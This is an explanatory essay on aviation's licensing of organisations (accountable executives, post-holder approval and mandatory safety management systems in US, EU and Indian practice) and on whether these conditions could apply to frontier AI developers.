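# Accountable executives and mandatory safety management systems: aviation's rules and their use for frontier AI developers

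## How aviation licenses organisations as well as aircraft

Before a company may sell seats on a flight, government regulators must approve the aircraft, the people who fly and repair it, and the company itself. To approve the company, the regulator checks who holds the senior safety posts, whether one named person, the accountable executive, answers for safety, and whether the company runs a safety management system (SMS), a documented way of finding and controlling hazards. These conditions developed from the 1990s onwards, and in 2024 the United States extended the SMS requirement to companies that design and build aircraft. Some recent laws and proposals for artificial intelligence companies contain similar duties.

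### The approvals between a company and a passenger

An aircraft design needs a type certificate, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues in the United States. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) sets out the steps. The agency first sets the "certification basis", the rules that the particular design must meet. The manufacturer then drafts plans stating which tests, analyses or simulations will show compliance with each rule. Ground and flight tests follow, and FAA staff inspect the prototypes. Certifying a new type takes between five and nine years, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* (last updated in 2020).

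A type certificate covers one design but doesn't permit a manufacturer to build it in quantity. For that, the manufacturer needs a production certificate, for which the regulator assesses the company rather than the aircraft. The FAA's *Production Certificates* describes an audit of the applicant's organisation, factory and quality system to check whether the company can consistently produce copies that match the approved design.

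Each finished aircraft also needs its own certificate of airworthiness. Under the European Union's basic aviation regulation of 2018, the applicant must show that the aircraft conforms to the certified design and is in a condition for safe operation. The certificate stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules.

Aviation regulators also license individuals. EU law requires pilots to hold a licence and a medical certificate, and staff who release aircraft to service after maintenance to hold a licence. The authority may limit, suspend or revoke either licence if its holder stops meeting the rules. The FAA certifies pilots, mechanics, repairers and the dispatchers who plan and follow flights from the ground.

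A company with certified aircraft and licensed crews still may not carry passengers or cargo for pay without an air operator certificate (called an air carrier certificate in American documents). Under US law, as quoted in the FAA's *Introduction to Certification*, the head of the agency must find, after investigation, that the applicant is properly equipped and "able to operate safely". This is a broad test of the applicant's ability, and inspecting its aircraft can settle only part of it.

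Congress has authorised the FAA to issue nine kinds of certificate, according to the preamble to *Safety Management Systems* (2024), the FAA rule that widened the SMS requirement. Only the type certificate and the airworthiness certificate concern the aircraft itself. Most of the others go to organisations: design firms, manufacturers, airlines, airports, and "air agencies" such as repair stations.

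### Who sets the rules

The common standards come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), an intergovernmental body that states founded under a convention signed in Chicago in 1944. Its member states agree on technical standards and then write them into their own law. Each state has sovereign authority to interpret and enforce them, and ICAO itself licenses nobody. A state may depart from a standard, but according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*, Article 38 of the convention obliges that state to notify ICAO of the difference immediately.

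ICAO has an audit programme, set up in 1999. Its auditors examine the laws, resources and oversight capacity of the 193 member governments. ICAO stresses that they do not examine airlines or airports, so the national regulator is responsible for noticing if an airline's management is weak.

In the United States, that regulator is the FAA, which writes the detailed safety rules, issues the certificates and inspects the holders. Congress gives the FAA its powers and sometimes orders it to make a particular rule, as in 2010, when it told the agency to require airlines to have SMSs.

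In Europe, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopt the basic regulation, and the European Commission adds the detailed rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues type certificates. The national authority of an airline's home state usually issues its air operator certificate, but the state can transfer that responsibility to EASA.

### An application, from first contact to certificate

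A would-be American airline begins by submitting a short form called the pre-application statement of intent. The FAA first checks whether it has staff available for the project. Once it does, the applicant works through two checklists in the FAA's *Completing the Pre-Application Checklist*. At least 60 days before the date it wants for its formal application meeting, the company must send one letter proposing managers for the posts the rules require and another designating its accountable executive. The manuals, leases and training plans are due 30 days before the meeting, so the FAA has the names of the people in charge before it must receive the manuals.

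The first review is quick, and the FAA returns the whole application if items are missing. If the package is complete, the team picks a random sample of the applicant's processes and tries to answer the inspectors' standard questions about them using only the company's documents.

The FAA then does a fuller reading, which it calls design assessment. Inspectors compare each process with the regulation behind it and with that regulation's purpose. The agency wants policies and procedures that let the company manage hazards and risks, and according to its *Completing the Certification Process*, it "is not looking for the absence of hazards and risks". The SMS has its own list of questions at this stage, and the FAA accepts the design only if every answer is yes. For the rest of the certification, the applicant must use its own procedure for analysing hazards and rating their risk, which in effect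 lets it practise on its own launch.

In the performance assessment that follows, the FAA checks whether the company does what its manuals describe. The accountable executive must first confirm that the company is ready, based on an internal audit whose results go to the FAA. Staff then talk through scenarios with the certification team in tabletop exercises. After that, the company carries out evacuation and ditching demonstrations where the rules require them, and finally proving flights. Meanwhile, inspectors review the SMS a second time, now that it is in use.

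If the company passes, the FAA issues the certificate together with operations specifications, which set out what kinds of flying the airline may do. The agency sends no separate approval for the SMS, because issuing the certificate means it has accepted the SMS. Managers from the FAA branch that ran the certification and the FAA office that will oversee the airline must both agree before the agency issues the certificate.

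The European process is similar. EASA's *5 phases to an AOC* (2024) asks for a formal application at least 90 days before the planned start of operations, signed by the proposed accountable executive and the manager who will monitor compliance. Separate checklists cover the SMS, the acceptance of the accountable executive and other managers, and those managers' qualifications. The managers responsible for flight operations, crew training, ground operations and continuing airworthiness are called post-holders. EASA reads their CVs and those of the safety and compliance managers, and may interview the accountable executive and the post-holders. Its inspectors later observe the company on demonstration flights and in its offices, and look at staff numbers, crew rostering and how the company handles risk.

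EASA classes applicants as complex or non-complex operators, which affects how elaborate a management system they need. The classification depends on factors such as the number of aircraft types, the amount of work under contract, and whether the company employs more than 20 full-time staff.

The regulator continues to oversee an airline's management after issuing its certificate. An airline under EASA's oversight that wants to replace a post-holder should normally apply at least 20 days ahead. For most other changes to the certificate, the notice period is 30 days, and if a change is more than minor, the airline should attach its own assessment of the risks.

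American airlines also need a second, economic licence, which involves another examination of their managers. The Department of Transportation's *U.S. Air Carriers* describes a three-part test of whether a company is "fit, willing, and able". It covers the competence of key personnel, the financial plan, and any record of safety violations or consumer fraud by the company, its owners or its managers. The airline must stay fit to keep the licence, and must promptly tell the department about any major change in its management team. EU states also check an applicant's finances and legal status alongside the safety certification.

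### Acceptance and declaration

The procedures described above require acceptance, which means the regulator examines a system and agrees to it before the company may operate. Aviation law also has a lighter procedure called declaration. The European Union defines a declaration as a written statement, made under the sole responsibility of the person or company concerned, that it meets the requirements. The regulator can still inspect the system, but does so later, so the company may be operating with a system that nobody outside it has examined.

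EU law bases the choice between a certificate and a declaration on the nature and risk of the activity. Regulators must consider, among other things, whether the public is on board and how far the people exposed to a risk can assess and control it. Airline passengers can do very little of either, and airlines need a certificate. The EU's air operations rules provide for declarations from operators with no ordinary passengers, such as companies doing commercial specialised work from aircraft or owners flying complex aircraft non-commercially.

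In the United States, whether the FAA assesses a company's SMS in advance depends partly on when the company entered the business. When the FAA extended the SMS requirement to commuter, charter and air-tour operators in 2024, it gave existing companies until May 2027 to build a system and declare that it complied. The agency will review those systems during routine surveillance, whereas it assesses a new company's SMS as part of the application. Existing airlines, whose systems the FAA had accepted years earlier, had to revise them to meet the new rule but did not have to submit the revisions for acceptance. The FAA had proposed requiring them to do so, but dropped the idea on the ground that its existing oversight could check the revisions.

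Accepting a company's declaration saves the regulator a great deal of work, and this may be a reasonable trade-off when the company has an operating history. A declaration provides much weaker assurance when the company is new or the system is untried.

### Why a regulator looks at how a company is run

Regulators cannot watch every flight or inspect every part. In 2020 the FAA's aircraft certification service had just over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists, who were responsible for nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers. The agency deals with this partly by letting qualified people at the manufacturers do some of the certification work on its behalf, and partly by licensing organisations.

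Manufacturing is the clearest example of the regulator relying on its approval of a company instead of checking every product. A company with a type certificate but no production certificate may build aircraft for up to six months, but it must present each one to the FAA for inspection. The agency warns of delays even during this period, citing its limited resources, and normally stops inspecting when the six months end. A company with a production certificate can obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft without further showing that it conforms to the approved design.

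The reasoning for airlines is similar, though nobody could ever check everything. An inspector in the cockpit learns about one crew on one day, but the way the company trains its crews, draws up their rosters and follows up defects affects all the flights the inspector never sees. The FAA adds that companies are "closest to the hazards" and know the most about their own operations. In its example, an airline's pilots begin to find landings at a certain airport harder than before. One pilot's remark means little, but a company that collects such remarks can spot the pattern and warn the airport. An inspector who samples flights would probably miss it.

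Scholars of regulation call this approach management-based. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes rules that direct companies to plan for a public goal and leave them flexibility in how to reach it. Requiring an airline to find and control its own hazards is an example. Of the two older approaches, technology-based regulation prescribes the equipment or method, such as carrying flight recorders, while performance-based regulation sets a result, such as a limit on aircraft noise, and lets the company find the means. An earlier version of the work (Coglianese and Lazer, 2001) describes the change as a shift in power, in which discretion over policy moves from the regulator to the company and government supplies the guidelines for judging the company's management.

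The two authors acknowledge that the approach has drawbacks. Regulators have to step in at several stages of a company's work, as the long certification process for airlines illustrates, and it is often unclear what "good management" means. A checklist on which every answer must be yes can establish that a procedure exists and covers the right topics, but it is much harder to establish whether staff will follow it when a flight is late and money is short. The FAA openly assumes that a well-designed process "should be performing the way it was intended". Proving flights test that assumption, but only for a few weeks or so and with everyone on their best behaviour.

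Aviation never relied on management-based rules alone. Airlines with an SMS must still obey limits on crew duty hours, carry the equipment the law prescribes, and fly aircraft whose designs have passed detailed technical tests. Because the management rules supplement an extensive set of technical rules, anyone who wants to copy them into another industry has to ask what technical rules that industry already has.

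### Frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Laws usually define these developers by computing power and revenue. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers developers of models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company designs a product, as an aircraft manufacturer does, and runs it every day as a service to the public, as an airline does. Outsiders can test only a small sample of what its models do, and its own staff know the most about them, so aviation's case for examining how a company is run seems at first sight to apply to AI developers too. The question is whether aviation's licence conditions would work for them: a regulator's acceptance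 of the key managers, a single accountable executive, and a mandatory safety management system.

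## The people a regulator must accept before an airline may fly

The United States has required airlines to employ a full-time director of safety since the 1990s, but it added the accountable executive to its regulations only in 2015. European rules have required an accountable executive since the 1990s and cover the post of safety manager only in guidance.

### The rules since the 1990s

The FAA adopted Part 119, its regulation on certifying airlines and charter companies, in December 1995. The current text, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires an airline to have enough qualified managers and technical staff "to ensure the highest degree of safety in its operations". The same sentence appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008). The FAA last revised the detailed qualifications in July 2023.

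In the mid-1990s, the Joint Aviation Authorities, an association of European national regulators, drew up common airline rules called JAR-OPS 1. An airline had to name an accountable executive (an "accountable manager" in European texts) and post-holders for flight operations, maintenance, crew training and ground operations. All of them had to be "acceptable to the Authority". The EU made a version of these rules binding in 2008 and later replaced it with Regulation 965/2012, which is still in force.

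The 2012 regulation dropped the word "acceptable", but the regulator can still turn a candidate down. According to EASA's *FAQ n.19140*, last updated in 2014, the regulator checks the nominations as part of a company's first application for an air operator certificate, and issuing the certificate covers them. Any later change of post-holder requires the regulator's prior approval.

### The posts and who may fill them

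An American airline must fill five posts with full-time staff. These are the qualifications for an airline that flies large aircraft:

| Post | Licence | Minimum experience |
|---|---|---|
| Director of safety | None specified | None specified |
| Director of operations | Airline transport pilot certificate | 3 of the last 6 years as a manager with operational control, and 3 years as pilot in command |
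| Chief pilot | Airline transport pilot certificate with the right ratings | 3 years as pilot in command |
| Director of maintenance | Mechanic certificate for airframes and engines | 3 of the last 6 years maintaining or repairing aircraft, 1 year returning aircraft to service, and 1 year supervising |
| Chief inspector | The same mechanic certificate, held for 3 years | 3 years maintaining different types of large aircraft, including 1 as an inspector, and 1 year supervising |

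The director of safety has to meet only the general test that applies to all five managers and to anyone else in a position to control operations. The test requires suitable training, experience and expertise, and a full understanding of the safety standards, regulations and company manuals that bear on the person's work. The FAA therefore has fewer specific requirements to cite if it doubts a candidate for director of safety than if it doubts a candidate for chief pilot.

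Commuter and charter companies need only a director of operations, a chief pilot and a director of maintenance, and the rule doesn't say they must work full-time. A company that uses a single pilot needs none of them. The FAA can also approve a different set of posts for a company, including a large airline, that shows it can operate safely with them.

The binding European rules set no minimum years of experience for post-holders, but EASA's guidance does. Under that guidance, post-holders for flight operations, crew training and ground operations should have five years of relevant work experience, at least two of them in aviation, as well as management experience. The head of flight operations should hold or have held a pilot's licence for the type of flying the airline does, and if that licence has lapsed, the deputy should have a valid one. The head of crew training, or a deputy, should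 be a current instructor on one of the airline's aircraft types.

Some airlines contract out the management of continuing airworthiness, which means keeping the aircraft fit to fly. The post-holder then supervises the contract and should not be an employee of the contractor. If the airline and the contractor belong to the same business group, EASA expects the post-holder to think critically and avoid becoming complacent about the relationship.

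EASA's guidance also makes it harder for an airline to nominate a respected person who does little of the work. A post-holder should not hold a post at another airline unless the regulators concerned agree, and should have a contract for enough hours to do the job. One person may hold several posts, and may also be the accountable executive, if the scale of the operation allows it. In the smallest organisation EASA envisages, one person fills every post and someone independent carries out the audits.

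European airlines also have a compliance monitoring manager, who checks that the company follows the regulations and its own procedures. According to EASA, this manager should have direct access to the accountable executive and should not be one of the post-holders. Staff should not audit work they are responsible for. In a small company, the accountable executive may take on this role, which saves a salary but makes the monitoring much less independent.

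### What acceptance involves

*Checklist Nominated persons qualification review* (2026), from North Macedonia's Civil Aviation Agency, shows how a national authority applies the EU rules. The inspector signs a statement that they have no conflict of interest with the airline. The form then lists each requirement, with one column for the airline's self-assessment and another for the agency's assessment. The inspector marks each item as compliant or non-compliant, or adds a remark.

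The airline submits each candidate's qualifications and experience, and the inspector compares them with the scope of the operation and, for the crew training post, with the fleet. The airline must also explain how the accountable executive can ensure that all its activities are financed.

Some of these items are easy to check, such as a licence or five years of employment. Others depend on the inspector's opinion. According to the same checklist, a safety manager should have "interpersonal, influencing and leadership skills" and "professional integrity", but the form includes no way to measure either. An interview probably reveals more about these qualities than a CV, but two competent inspectors could still disagree about the same candidate.

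American rules leave less to judgment, because the regulation itself sets the minimum experience for four of the five posts. The FAA may grant a deviation to a candidate who falls short, but only if the manager of the relevant FAA division finds that the person has comparable experience and can do the work effectively. The agency considers the size and scope of the operation, and it can withdraw the deviation at any time. EASA's guidance has a similar exception for particular cases.

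The FAA may also consider a candidate's history. Under Part 119, it can refuse a certificate to a company that plans to give a key post to someone who controlled, or held a similar post at, an airline whose certificate the agency has revoked or is revoking. This applies only if the person materially contributed to the revocation. The FAA can refuse on similar grounds if someone with such a history would control the new company or own a substantial part of it. These provisions let the FAA stop such people from starting again under another name.

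Part 119 also restricts how airlines can use people they hire from the FAA. For two years after leaving the agency, an inspector who oversaw an airline may not represent that airline before the FAA.

When a manager leaves, an American airline has 10 days to tell the FAA about the change or vacancy, so the agency may learn of a new chief pilot after the appointment. Part 119 sets no limit on how long a post may stay empty, although an airline without a director of maintenance violates the requirement to have one. European airlines give notice in advance, and should already have arranged who will supervise the work when a post-holder is absent.

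The European safety manager is a partial exception. According to EASA's FAQ, the binding rules don't mention the role, so replacing the safety manager doesn't require prior approval unless the accountable executive also holds the job. The airline must still notify the regulator, and North Macedonia's Civil Aviation Agency asks for the same 20 days' notice as for a post-holder.

### What the accountable executive must do

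The FAA defines the accountable executive in section 5.25 of its safety management regulation. The person may hold any other job in the company but must satisfy four conditions:

- They have final authority over the operations that the company's certificate allows. A manager whose decision to stop flying could be overruled by a superior would not seem to qualify.
- They control the financial resources that those operations require.
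- They control the human resources, so they can hire more mechanics or move pilots to where the company needs them.
- They retain ultimate responsibility for the safety performance of the operations.

The section then requires the executive to ensure that the safety management system is properly implemented and performing in all relevant parts of the company. They must develop and sign the company's safety policy, communicate it to staff, and regularly review whether it still suits the company. They must regularly review the company's safety performance and order action where it is substandard. Another section requires them to approve the emergency response plan, if the company needs one.

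An airline's safety policy must include a clear statement about providing the resources that its safety management system needs. The accountable executive's signature on the policy matters because that person also controls those resources, and would find it hard to argue later that someone else decided how much to spend. European airlines have a comparable document, in which the accountable executive confirms that the company will continuously follow the rules and its own manuals.

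International and European definitions are shorter. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) defines the accountable executive as a "single, identifiable person" responsible for the effective and efficient performance of the SMS. The definition contains nothing about money or staff, so on its own it could fit a safety director with a small budget.

Britain kept the EU's definition of the accountable executive after leaving the union. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *ORO.GEN.210 Personnel requirements*, the accountable executive has the authority to ensure that the company can finance all its activities and carry them out in accordance with the rules. The executive is also responsible for establishing and maintaining an effective management system, and the post-holders are "ultimately responsible" to the executive. The UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.200 Management system* requires clear lines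 of responsibility throughout the company, including the executive's direct accountability for safety.

The American definition is the most demanding on paper because it also requires final authority over operations and control of staff. An ordinary airline would probably nominate its chief executive or chief operating officer under any of the three definitions. The choice of definition matters more when a parent group or an owner controls the budget, because the American wording gives the regulator firmer grounds for rejecting a nominee who has to ask for money.

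### Why the test is control of resources

Neither the American nor the European definition requires the accountable executive to have been a pilot or an engineer. The rules for organisations that manage continuing airworthiness show most clearly how little technical knowledge the role requires. The UK CAA's *CAMO.A.305 Personnel requirements* requires the accountable executive to "demonstrate a basic understanding" of the regulation. The North Macedonian inspector checks for adequate knowledge of the rules, but also for "sufficient financial autonomy".

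Many of the ways to reduce risk cost money. An airline may need more reserve pilots, longer maintenance stops or additional simulator training, all of which reduce profit or take aircraft out of service. A director of operations may see that the crews are stretched, but if someone else sets the recruitment budget, the director can only ask for more pilots. The accountable executive controls the budget and so cannot give that excuse. The post-holders supply the technical knowledge, so regulators examine their licences and experience more closely than the executive's.

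The accountable executive need not be the chief executive. If someone else holds the role, the regulator should be assured that this person has direct access to the chief executive and the funding that air operations require, according to the EU guidance that North Macedonia's checklist reproduces. Under the airworthiness rules, the same person must be the accountable executive for both flying and managing airworthiness. If two people held these roles, each could blame the other when an aircraft flew with a defect that the company had put off repairing.

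An executive with a budget and a basic understanding of the rules depends heavily on what others report. European regulations therefore give the compliance manager direct access to the executive, and US regulations require designated managers to report regularly on how the SMS is performing and where it needs improvement. These channels work only if people use them to deliver bad news, which a regulator cannot establish from an organisation chart.

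An AI developer that named its most respected safety researcher as the accountable person would satisfy aviation's test only if that researcher also controlled the money and staff and had the final say over operations.

### Delegation and personal liability

The accountable executive may delegate almost all of the daily work. Under section 5.25, the executive must designate enough managers to coordinate the SMS, help staff identify hazards and analyse risks, monitor whether the controls work, and promote safety throughout the company. These managers act "on behalf of the accountable executive", who remains ultimately responsible.

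The company can let lower-level managers accept risks, but it must identify in advance which levels of management have that authority. If something goes wrong, investigators can then check whether the person who accepted the risk was authorized to do so. If a scheduling manager accepted a risk that only a vice president had authority to accept, investigators can ask specifically whether the fault lies with the manager or with the company for letting the practice develop.

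It is less clear whether any of this makes the executive personally liable. Section 5.25 contains no fine or other penalty for an executive who neglects the duties, but it does impose them on the individual by title. Section 119.65 likewise requires the managers in the five posts to carry out their duties so as to maintain safe operations. A court could use these provisions to judge what the person should have done, but the liability would normally have to come from other law.

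The Helios Airways case shows how much the outcome of a prosecution can depend on the court. One of the Cypriot company's airliners crashed near Athens in 2005, killing all 121 people on board. In 2011 a court in Cyprus acquitted the company officials who stood trial there. In 2012 a Greek court convicted four former officials, including the chief executive, of manslaughter. Neither criminal trial depended on a special offence for accountable executives or post-holders. After the two 737 MAX crashes, American prosecutors charged only one individual, a technical pilot at Boeing.

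Regulators can also act against individuals by refusing to approve a manager or telling an airline to remove one, which may end a career without any finding of legal liability. The FAA can have a similar effect when it rejects a company because a manager played a part in an earlier revocation. India's regulator has recently used such powers publicly.

### India's orders against named managers

On 20 June 2025 the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), India's aviation regulator, ordered Air India to remove a divisional vice president, a chief manager of crew scheduling and a planning executive from all work on crew scheduling and rostering. StratNews Global, citing directives that Reuters had reviewed, reported that the case concerned two flights from Bengaluru to London in May that had exceeded the pilots' 10-hour limit on flight time. The order was unrelated to the crash of an Air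 India aircraft in Ahmedabad eight days earlier. The Week's *DGCA orders AI to remove 3 officials for rostering lapses* (2025), in which "AI" means Air India, reports that the regulator sent a separate notice asking the airline to explain violations of the limits on duty time.

The order also cited repeated violations in which the airline had scheduled crew despite lapses in their licences, rest or recent flying experience. As The Wire reported, the DGCA objected that Air India had not strictly disciplined the three officials responsible, and told the airline to investigate them internally and report the result. Air India complied. According to Outlook Business' *DGCA Asks Air India to Remove Its 3 Officials From All Roles*, the chief operations officer took over in the interim.

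The order is troubling for two reasons. First, a planning executive is far below the level at which regulators normally approve appointments, so the DGCA was in effect making staffing decisions inside the company. Second, according to the passage that Outlook Business quotes, Air India had disclosed the scheduling violations voluntarily. Aviation relies on companies and employees to report their own mistakes, and some may hesitate if a colleague could lose their job as a result. The DGCA would presumably answer that the violations had continued and the company had not dealt with them.

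The second case began with new limits on pilots' duty hours, intended to prevent fatigue. The government told India's Parliament that the limits took effect in two phases, in July and November 2025, and that IndiGo, the country's largest airline, had given assurances that it would comply and was ready for its winter schedule. In early December, IndiGo's crew rosters broke down and the airline cancelled flights on a large scale, stranding thousands of passengers.

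The DGCA sent notices demanding explanations to IndiGo's chief executive, Pieter Elbers, and to its chief operating officer, Isidre Porqueras, who was the accountable executive. They had 24 hours to reply, according to News On AIR's *DGCA issues a show-cause notice to IndiGo CEO Pieter Elbers* (2025). In its notice to Elbers, the DGCA wrote "you have failed in your duty", as quoted in the Deccan Herald's *DGCA issues show cause notice to IndiGo CEO on flight disruptions* (2025). In a stock exchange filing, *Clarification on news item appearing in Economic Times* (2025), IndiGo confirmed that it had received a notice.

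The DGCA issued eight orders in January 2026 after an inquiry. IndiGo listed them in another filing, its *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026). The DGCA cautioned the chief executive for inadequate oversight of flight operations. It formally warned the accountable executive for failing to assess how the winter schedule and the new duty limits would affect the airline. It also warned the senior vice president in charge of the operations control centre, and told IndiGo to relieve him of his operational responsibilities and give him no accountable position. It warned three other managers, including the director of flight operations.

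IndiGo also had to pay a fine of 222 million rupees, of which 204 million was for 68 days of continued non-compliance with the duty limits, at 3 million a day. It had to provide a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees as well, which the DGCA would release in stages as it verified reforms. The fine was about $2.45 million, or 0.31% of IndiGo's annual profit, according to Travel Tomorrow. Aviation consultant Mark Martin dismissed the penalties, telling a newspaper that apart from the minimal fine and some warnings "there is nothing significant", Outlook Business reported. The guarantee was more than twice the size of the fine and gave the company a better reason to change than the fine did.

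The personal consequences were uneven. Business Standard (2026) reported that in February IndiGo appointed a new head of the control centre, who would report to Porqueras, the accountable executive whom the DGCA had warned. Elbers resigned in March. Varghese's *IndiGo CEO Pieter Elbers resigns with immediate effect* reports that the company gave personal reasons. There is no public evidence that the regulator forced him out.

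### Figurehead or scapegoat?

The rules define the accountable executive by authority and money to stop a company from giving the title to someone with no real power. For the same reason, when someone other than the chief executive holds the post, a European regulator should check that person's funding and access to the chief executive. A nominee without a budget should fail this check, provided that the inspector looks beyond the documents. To prevent the same problem in the posts below, the rules require post-holders to work sufficient hours and, in general, to serve only one airline.

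An executive may control a budget but have no say over the growth plan that makes the budget too small. The Deccan Herald (2026) reports that the inquiry into IndiGo found an "overriding focus" on getting the most out of crew, aircraft and network, along with shortcomings in management structure. A chief operating officer rarely sets such a company-wide strategy alone. The DGCA seems to have recognised this, since it acted against the chief executive too. If a regulator deals only with the accountable executive, the people above that person have a reason to avoid holding the title themselves.

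In the Indian cases, the heaviest sanctions fell on people below the accountable executive. This doesn't fit the opposite worry, that the named executive will take the blame for failures with many causes while the company carries on as before. Air India's three officials lost their scheduling roles, and the head of IndiGo's control centre lost his role. The Free Press Journal noted that the DGCA "stopped short of demanding further resignations" among IndiGo's top executives. In its letters to those executives, however, the DGCA threatened harsher personal action if the planning failures recurred.

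Scapegoating remains a danger, but naming an accountable executive does not obviously cause it. Companies and governments looked for someone to blame long before these rules existed, and a junior manager is usually the easiest person to dismiss. An accountable executive accepts the role before anything has gone wrong, with written duties and the means to carry them out. Holding that person responsible is fairer than choosing a culprit afterwards, as long as the executive's powers are real and the company is also penalised. The role also makes it harder for top management to claim that scheduling was solely the scheduling department's responsibility, although in India the accountable executive received only a warning.

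Action against named managers can also draw attention away from the regulator. The DGCA had approved IndiGo's duty-time scheme and been assured by the airline that it was ready, but did not discover in time that IndiGo had too few crew for its schedule. About three months after the cancellations, the government moved the head of the DGCA to another department, according to The Pioneer's *DGCA chief Faiz Ahmed Kidwai transferred*.

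## The safety management system becomes a licence condition, 2006 to 2018

India's regulator warned IndiGo's accountable executive for failing to assess how a new winter schedule and new duty limits would affect the airline. A safety management system (SMS) should make a company assess such changes routinely, before they take effect. ICAO adopted its first standard on SMSs for airlines in March 2006. The United States issued its rule in 2015 and gave existing airlines until March 2018 to comply.

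### Looking for hazards before an accident

For most of aviation's history, regulators learned from crashes. Investigators worked out why an aircraft had come down, and the regulator then changed the design rules, the procedures or the training. This made flying much safer, but each lesson came only after an accident. Accidents also became so rare that an airline with none in 20 years couldn't tell from its record whether it was well run or lucky.

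An SMS relies on events that happen far more often than accidents. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *FAA Final Rule Requires Safety Management System for Airlines* (2015) describes tools for examining data from everyday operations, finding trends that may precede accidents, and reducing the risk. A hard landing or a missed inspection usually harms nobody, but a large airline may record hundreds of such events in a year. Accident investigation continues, and ICAO requires companies to use both reactive and proactive methods to find hazards.

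The FAA argued for the change in the preamble to its rule, *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015). The agency's accident investigation office identified 123 airline accidents from fiscal years 2001 to 2010 whose causes an SMS could have mitigated. The office had initially counted 172 but lowered the number after public comments. Even the lower figure may be too high, because it is easier to conclude that a system would have spotted a hazard after a crash has revealed it.

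### ICAO's standards, 2006 to 2026

The 2006 standard was an amendment to Annex 6, the part of ICAO's rules that covers the operation of aircraft. Provisions on safety management also appeared in the annexes on personnel licensing, airworthiness, air traffic services, accident investigation and airports. A conference in 2010 recommended a single annex on the subject, and ICAO produced Annex 19. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) gives the dates of each version:

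| Version | Adopted | Applicable from |
|---|---|---|
| First edition | 25 February 2013 | 14 November 2013 |
| Amendment 1 | 2 March 2016 | 7 November 2019 |
| Amendment 2 | 23 June 2025 | 26 November 2026 |

The first edition mainly gathered and reorganised existing provisions. ICAO had planned the work in two phases and left the substantive changes for the second.

Amendment 1 made those changes. It extended the SMS requirement, which already covered organisations that design or build aircraft, to those that design or build engines and propellers. It also protected safety data much more strongly, by turning guidance into standards and recommended practices. Governments must ensure that nobody uses voluntary safety reports in disciplinary, civil or criminal proceedings against employees or companies, or discloses them to the public. Exceptions apply, for example, where the facts reasonably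 suggest gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime.

The annex also lets a government use safety data for any corrective action that safety requires. Corrective action can be hard to distinguish from punishment. India's order against the three Air India managers, for example, could count as either.

Amendment 2 extends SMSs to companies that fly remotely piloted aircraft internationally, the organisations that maintain those aircraft, and certified heliports. It also recommends that governments periodically consider whether other sectors need SMSs, and ICAO mentions ground handling companies as a possibility. Companies that already have an SMS must now support it with a description of their systems, including where their work meets other organisations' work, and must look for hazards there. Their safety policies must state when disciplinary action would not apply.

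The amendment also requires more of regulators. ICAO had previously only recommended that governments review the safety performance of individual companies. Governments must now have a way to assess each company's SMS periodically and monitor its safety performance. ICAO also dropped the requirement for each country to establish an "acceptable level of safety performance", because governments had found this difficult. Governments must instead set safety objectives and choose indicators that show progress towards them.

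Annex 19 states what an SMS must contain, while ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* explains how to build one. The manual gives methods for rating risks, choosing indicators and adapting the system to a small company. ICAO published the fourth edition in 2018 and planned a fifth for the end of 2025.

### The Colgan Air crash and the act of 2010

On 12 February 2009, a turboprop operated by the regional airline Colgan Air stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, found that the captain had responded wrongly to a stall warning. It also criticised the airline's procedures for managing airspeed on approaches in icing conditions.

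The victims' families campaigned for stricter rules, and the resulting act became law on 1 August 2010. *Safety Provisions Include Airline Mandates*, by ARSA, a trade association of repair stations that disliked the new burdens, attributes the act's safety provisions to the families' "highly effective public lobbying campaign". Much of the act dealt with pilots, including their fatigue, training and minimum flying hours.

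In 2010, Section 215 ordered the FAA to require all airlines to have SMSs. By then, the FAA had already published voluntary guidance in June 2006, the NTSB had recommended a rule, and a 2009 bill had included a section on SMSs (U.S. Congress, 2009). The crash and the campaign probably gave the idea the political support it needed.

The text of the act, U.S. Congress' *111th Congress Public Law 216*, says little about what an SMS is. It defines the term as the programme in the FAA's 2006 guidance, "including any subsequent revisions thereto", which left the agency free to change the content. Congress did tell the FAA to consider including four existing programmes:

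- a scheme through which employees report safety problems;
- the routine analysis of data from flight recorders;
- audits in which observers watch crews on normal flights;
- an advanced method of training and qualifying pilots.

The act gave the FAA 90 days to propose a rule and 24 months to finish it. The agency published its proposal on 5 November 2010, a few days late, and the final rule on 8 January 2015, almost two and a half years late.

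### The rule of 2015

The new rule created Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations. It applied to about 90 airlines, but the FAA wrote it in general terms so that it could later extend the same requirements to charter companies, repair stations and manufacturers.

Existing airlines had to submit an implementation plan by 9 September 2015, and the FAA had to approve it by 9 March 2016. The airlines then had until 9 March 2018 to have an acceptable SMS. Any new airline that applied for a certificate after 9 March 2015 had to demonstrate an SMS during the application.

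Pinnacle Airlines, a regional carrier, objected to having the FAA approve the plans because it would have to wait for the agency whenever it wanted to change one. The FAA kept the requirement because it wanted extra control over whether airlines built their systems properly and on time. It added that changes in an airline's operations are one of the best-known sources of hazards and a main reason for closer oversight. But it decided to accept, rather than approve, the SMSs themselves, because an airline's operations change constantly and the airline must be able to adjust its SMS to deal with problems.

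Most airlines were trying safety management systems voluntarily before the rule made them compulsory. In January 2012, 72 of the roughly 90 airlines were taking part in an FAA pilot project, although only 17 had completed plans that the agency had validated.

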